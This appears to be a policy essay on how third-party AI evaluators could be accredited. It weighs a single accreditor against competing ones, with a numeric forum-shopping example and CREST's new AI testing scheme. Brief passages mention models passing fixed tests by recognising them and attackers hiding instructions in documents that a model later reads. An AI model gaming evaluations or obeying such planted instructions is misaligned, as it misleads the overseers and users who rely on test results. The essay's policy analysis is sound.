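The largest labs could capture a single body because they would supply most of its money and much of its expertise. If five labs paid equal fees, the body would lose a fifth of its budget when one left. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Brundage and colleagues would give the overseer varied sources of income and put many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries on its board. A related plan published by Tech Policy Press would pool donations in an independently managed fund so that donors couldn't choose who gets their money. But donors could still stop giving, as American accounting firms did when they disliked what their overseer planned to examine, so a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's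 would be better.

A central body might also lock in methods that turn out to be bad. Researchers still find it very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and they disagree about the main risks, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If an accreditor approved a fixed list of tests in 2027, evaluators might still have to run them in 2029, even after everyone knew that models could pass by recognising them. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting the methods change, and having a certification lapse when the model or its safeguards change enough to undermine it. Letting the methods change is a good solution as long as the accreditor's staff can tell a better method from one that is only easier.

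A single body is easier for politicians to control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing in place of a regulator under White House control. Making the body private would not necessarily protect it from that control. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, yet the SEC has replaced its leaders and the House has voted to abolish it. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a watchdog that would vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and would face the same political pressure as the PCAOB.

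Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. No single government could then take over the board, but one that disliked the board's decisions could stop recognising its accreditations. That would still be damaging, though evaluators would keep their standing in other countries.

New evaluators might struggle to qualify. The pooled fund described by Tech Policy Press, for example, would require a record of attacking AI models to find their flaws, which a new group may not be able to get without access to a lab. Tiered accreditation would help, since newcomers could start with limited work and build a record. An accreditor could also publish deadlines for its decisions. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, and wants the Office and member states to pay for competitions and grants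 that bring more evaluators into the market.

However, accreditation is meant to create some barrier to entry. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them. Without that protection in Gujarat, honest audit firms could not match prices too low to cover the cost of taking measurements.

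The hardest objection to a single accrediting body is the shortage of expert staff. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers, but no profession exists to do it. If there are 300 full-time specialists in frontier testing and an accreditor hires 30, a tenth fewer people are left to do the audits. If it hires administrators instead, it will have trouble judging new methods and will depend on the labs for advice.

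Brundage and colleagues would let the overseer pay more than the government does and would train academic researchers, including graduate students, to work on audits. An accreditor could also borrow specialists for a few weeks, as laboratory accreditors do, but the field is so small that many of them would be competitors of the evaluator under review. Training also takes time, and Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* urges policymakers to build up the supply of assessors before a crisis forces them to. A new accreditor could begin with what existing auditors know how to check, and add technical judgements as it found staff to make them.

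### Several competing accreditors

Having several accreditors would avoid some of these problems. A newcomer that one accreditor turned away could try another, and if politicians closed one, the rest would carry on. An accreditor with a better method could adopt it without waiting for the others. But evaluators could also choose the accreditor with the easiest requirements.

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, models how the owner of a technology picks an organisation to certify it. Users can't judge the technology, but they know how far each certifier favours owners over users. The owner therefore picks the most sympathetic certifier that users will still believe. The less attractive the technology looks, the tougher the certifier has to be, unless the owner makes concessions to users such as cheaper licences.

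If the model applies to AI, a well-known evaluator could manage with a lenient accreditation because buyers already trust it, while an unknown one would need a strict accreditation to be taken seriously. Whether competition rewarded leniency would therefore depend on what relying parties required.

Suppose evaluators' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and hospitals accept an accreditor only if the evaluators above its pass mark average at least 70. Three accreditors compete:

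| Pass mark | Average quality of evaluators who could pass | Do hospitals accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | No |
| 40 | 70 | Yes |
| 80 | 90 | Yes |

Evaluators have no reason to take a harder test than relying parties demand, so they apply to the accreditor with a pass mark of 40. If hospitals insisted on an average of 90, evaluators would have to apply to the strictest accreditor.

This depends on hospitals knowing how strict each accreditor is. If all three accreditations look the same to them, the strictest accreditor loses applicants without gaining reputation. A law could have the same effect if it required an "accredited" evaluator without specifying the accreditor. A developer that cared only about complying would then have no reason to seek an evaluator with more than the easiest accreditation.

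Applying to several accreditors in the hope that one says yes can be a problem even when all of them are equally strict. If each accreditor mistakenly passes a bad evaluator 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a bad evaluator that applies to four has a 34 per cent chance of being accredited by at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). Accreditors could reduce this chance by publishing refusals and requiring applicants to disclose earlier ones. They would also need someone to compare their standards, as peers do for national accreditation bodies.

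Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, proposes a system in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private verifiers compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal standing. Draft federal bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan include such verifiers, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which also considers having the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation vet models itself. Developers could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier. The clearinghouse would prevent this by assigning auditors.

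### CREST and other private schemes

Private organisations have started to accredit AI testers. CREST, an international cybersecurity nonprofit, accredits firms that break into clients' computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it launched an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

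CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence it requires for its conclusions, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The firm has to know how to test the whole system around a model, including the documents the model retrieves and the other software it can control, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model later reads. Firms outside CREST can apply, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary accreditation for security testing or apply for it at the same time. That requirement makes sense for security work, but it would be odd for a group that tests only whether models deceive their users.

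The demand came from CREST's own members, whose clients wanted to know more about their credentials for testing AI, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Compare the Cloud. Some buyers evidently do ask about credentials, which is a good sign for competing accreditors. But CREST says it also invites cybersecurity firms to join a working group that will help shape its standards, so firms can influence the standards they will later have to meet. Buyers and policymakers can join too, which may offset the firms' influence.

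Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with one that CREST opened in July for firms that use AI in their own security testing. By 28 July, more than 50 CREST members had begun the process of getting accredited or showing that they use AI responsibly, according to Simpson (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. A firm that is good at using AI to search a bank's network for weaknesses may still know little about how to attack the bank's chatbot.

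Desai describes a different approach from the accounting profession. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that works on insurance for AI, have combined an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This certifies the agents and the companies behind them, but does not accredit the people who test the agents. Quarterly tests can keep up with a changing product, but Desai notes that better methods do not guarantee credible results, because assessors must still show that they are competent and independent.
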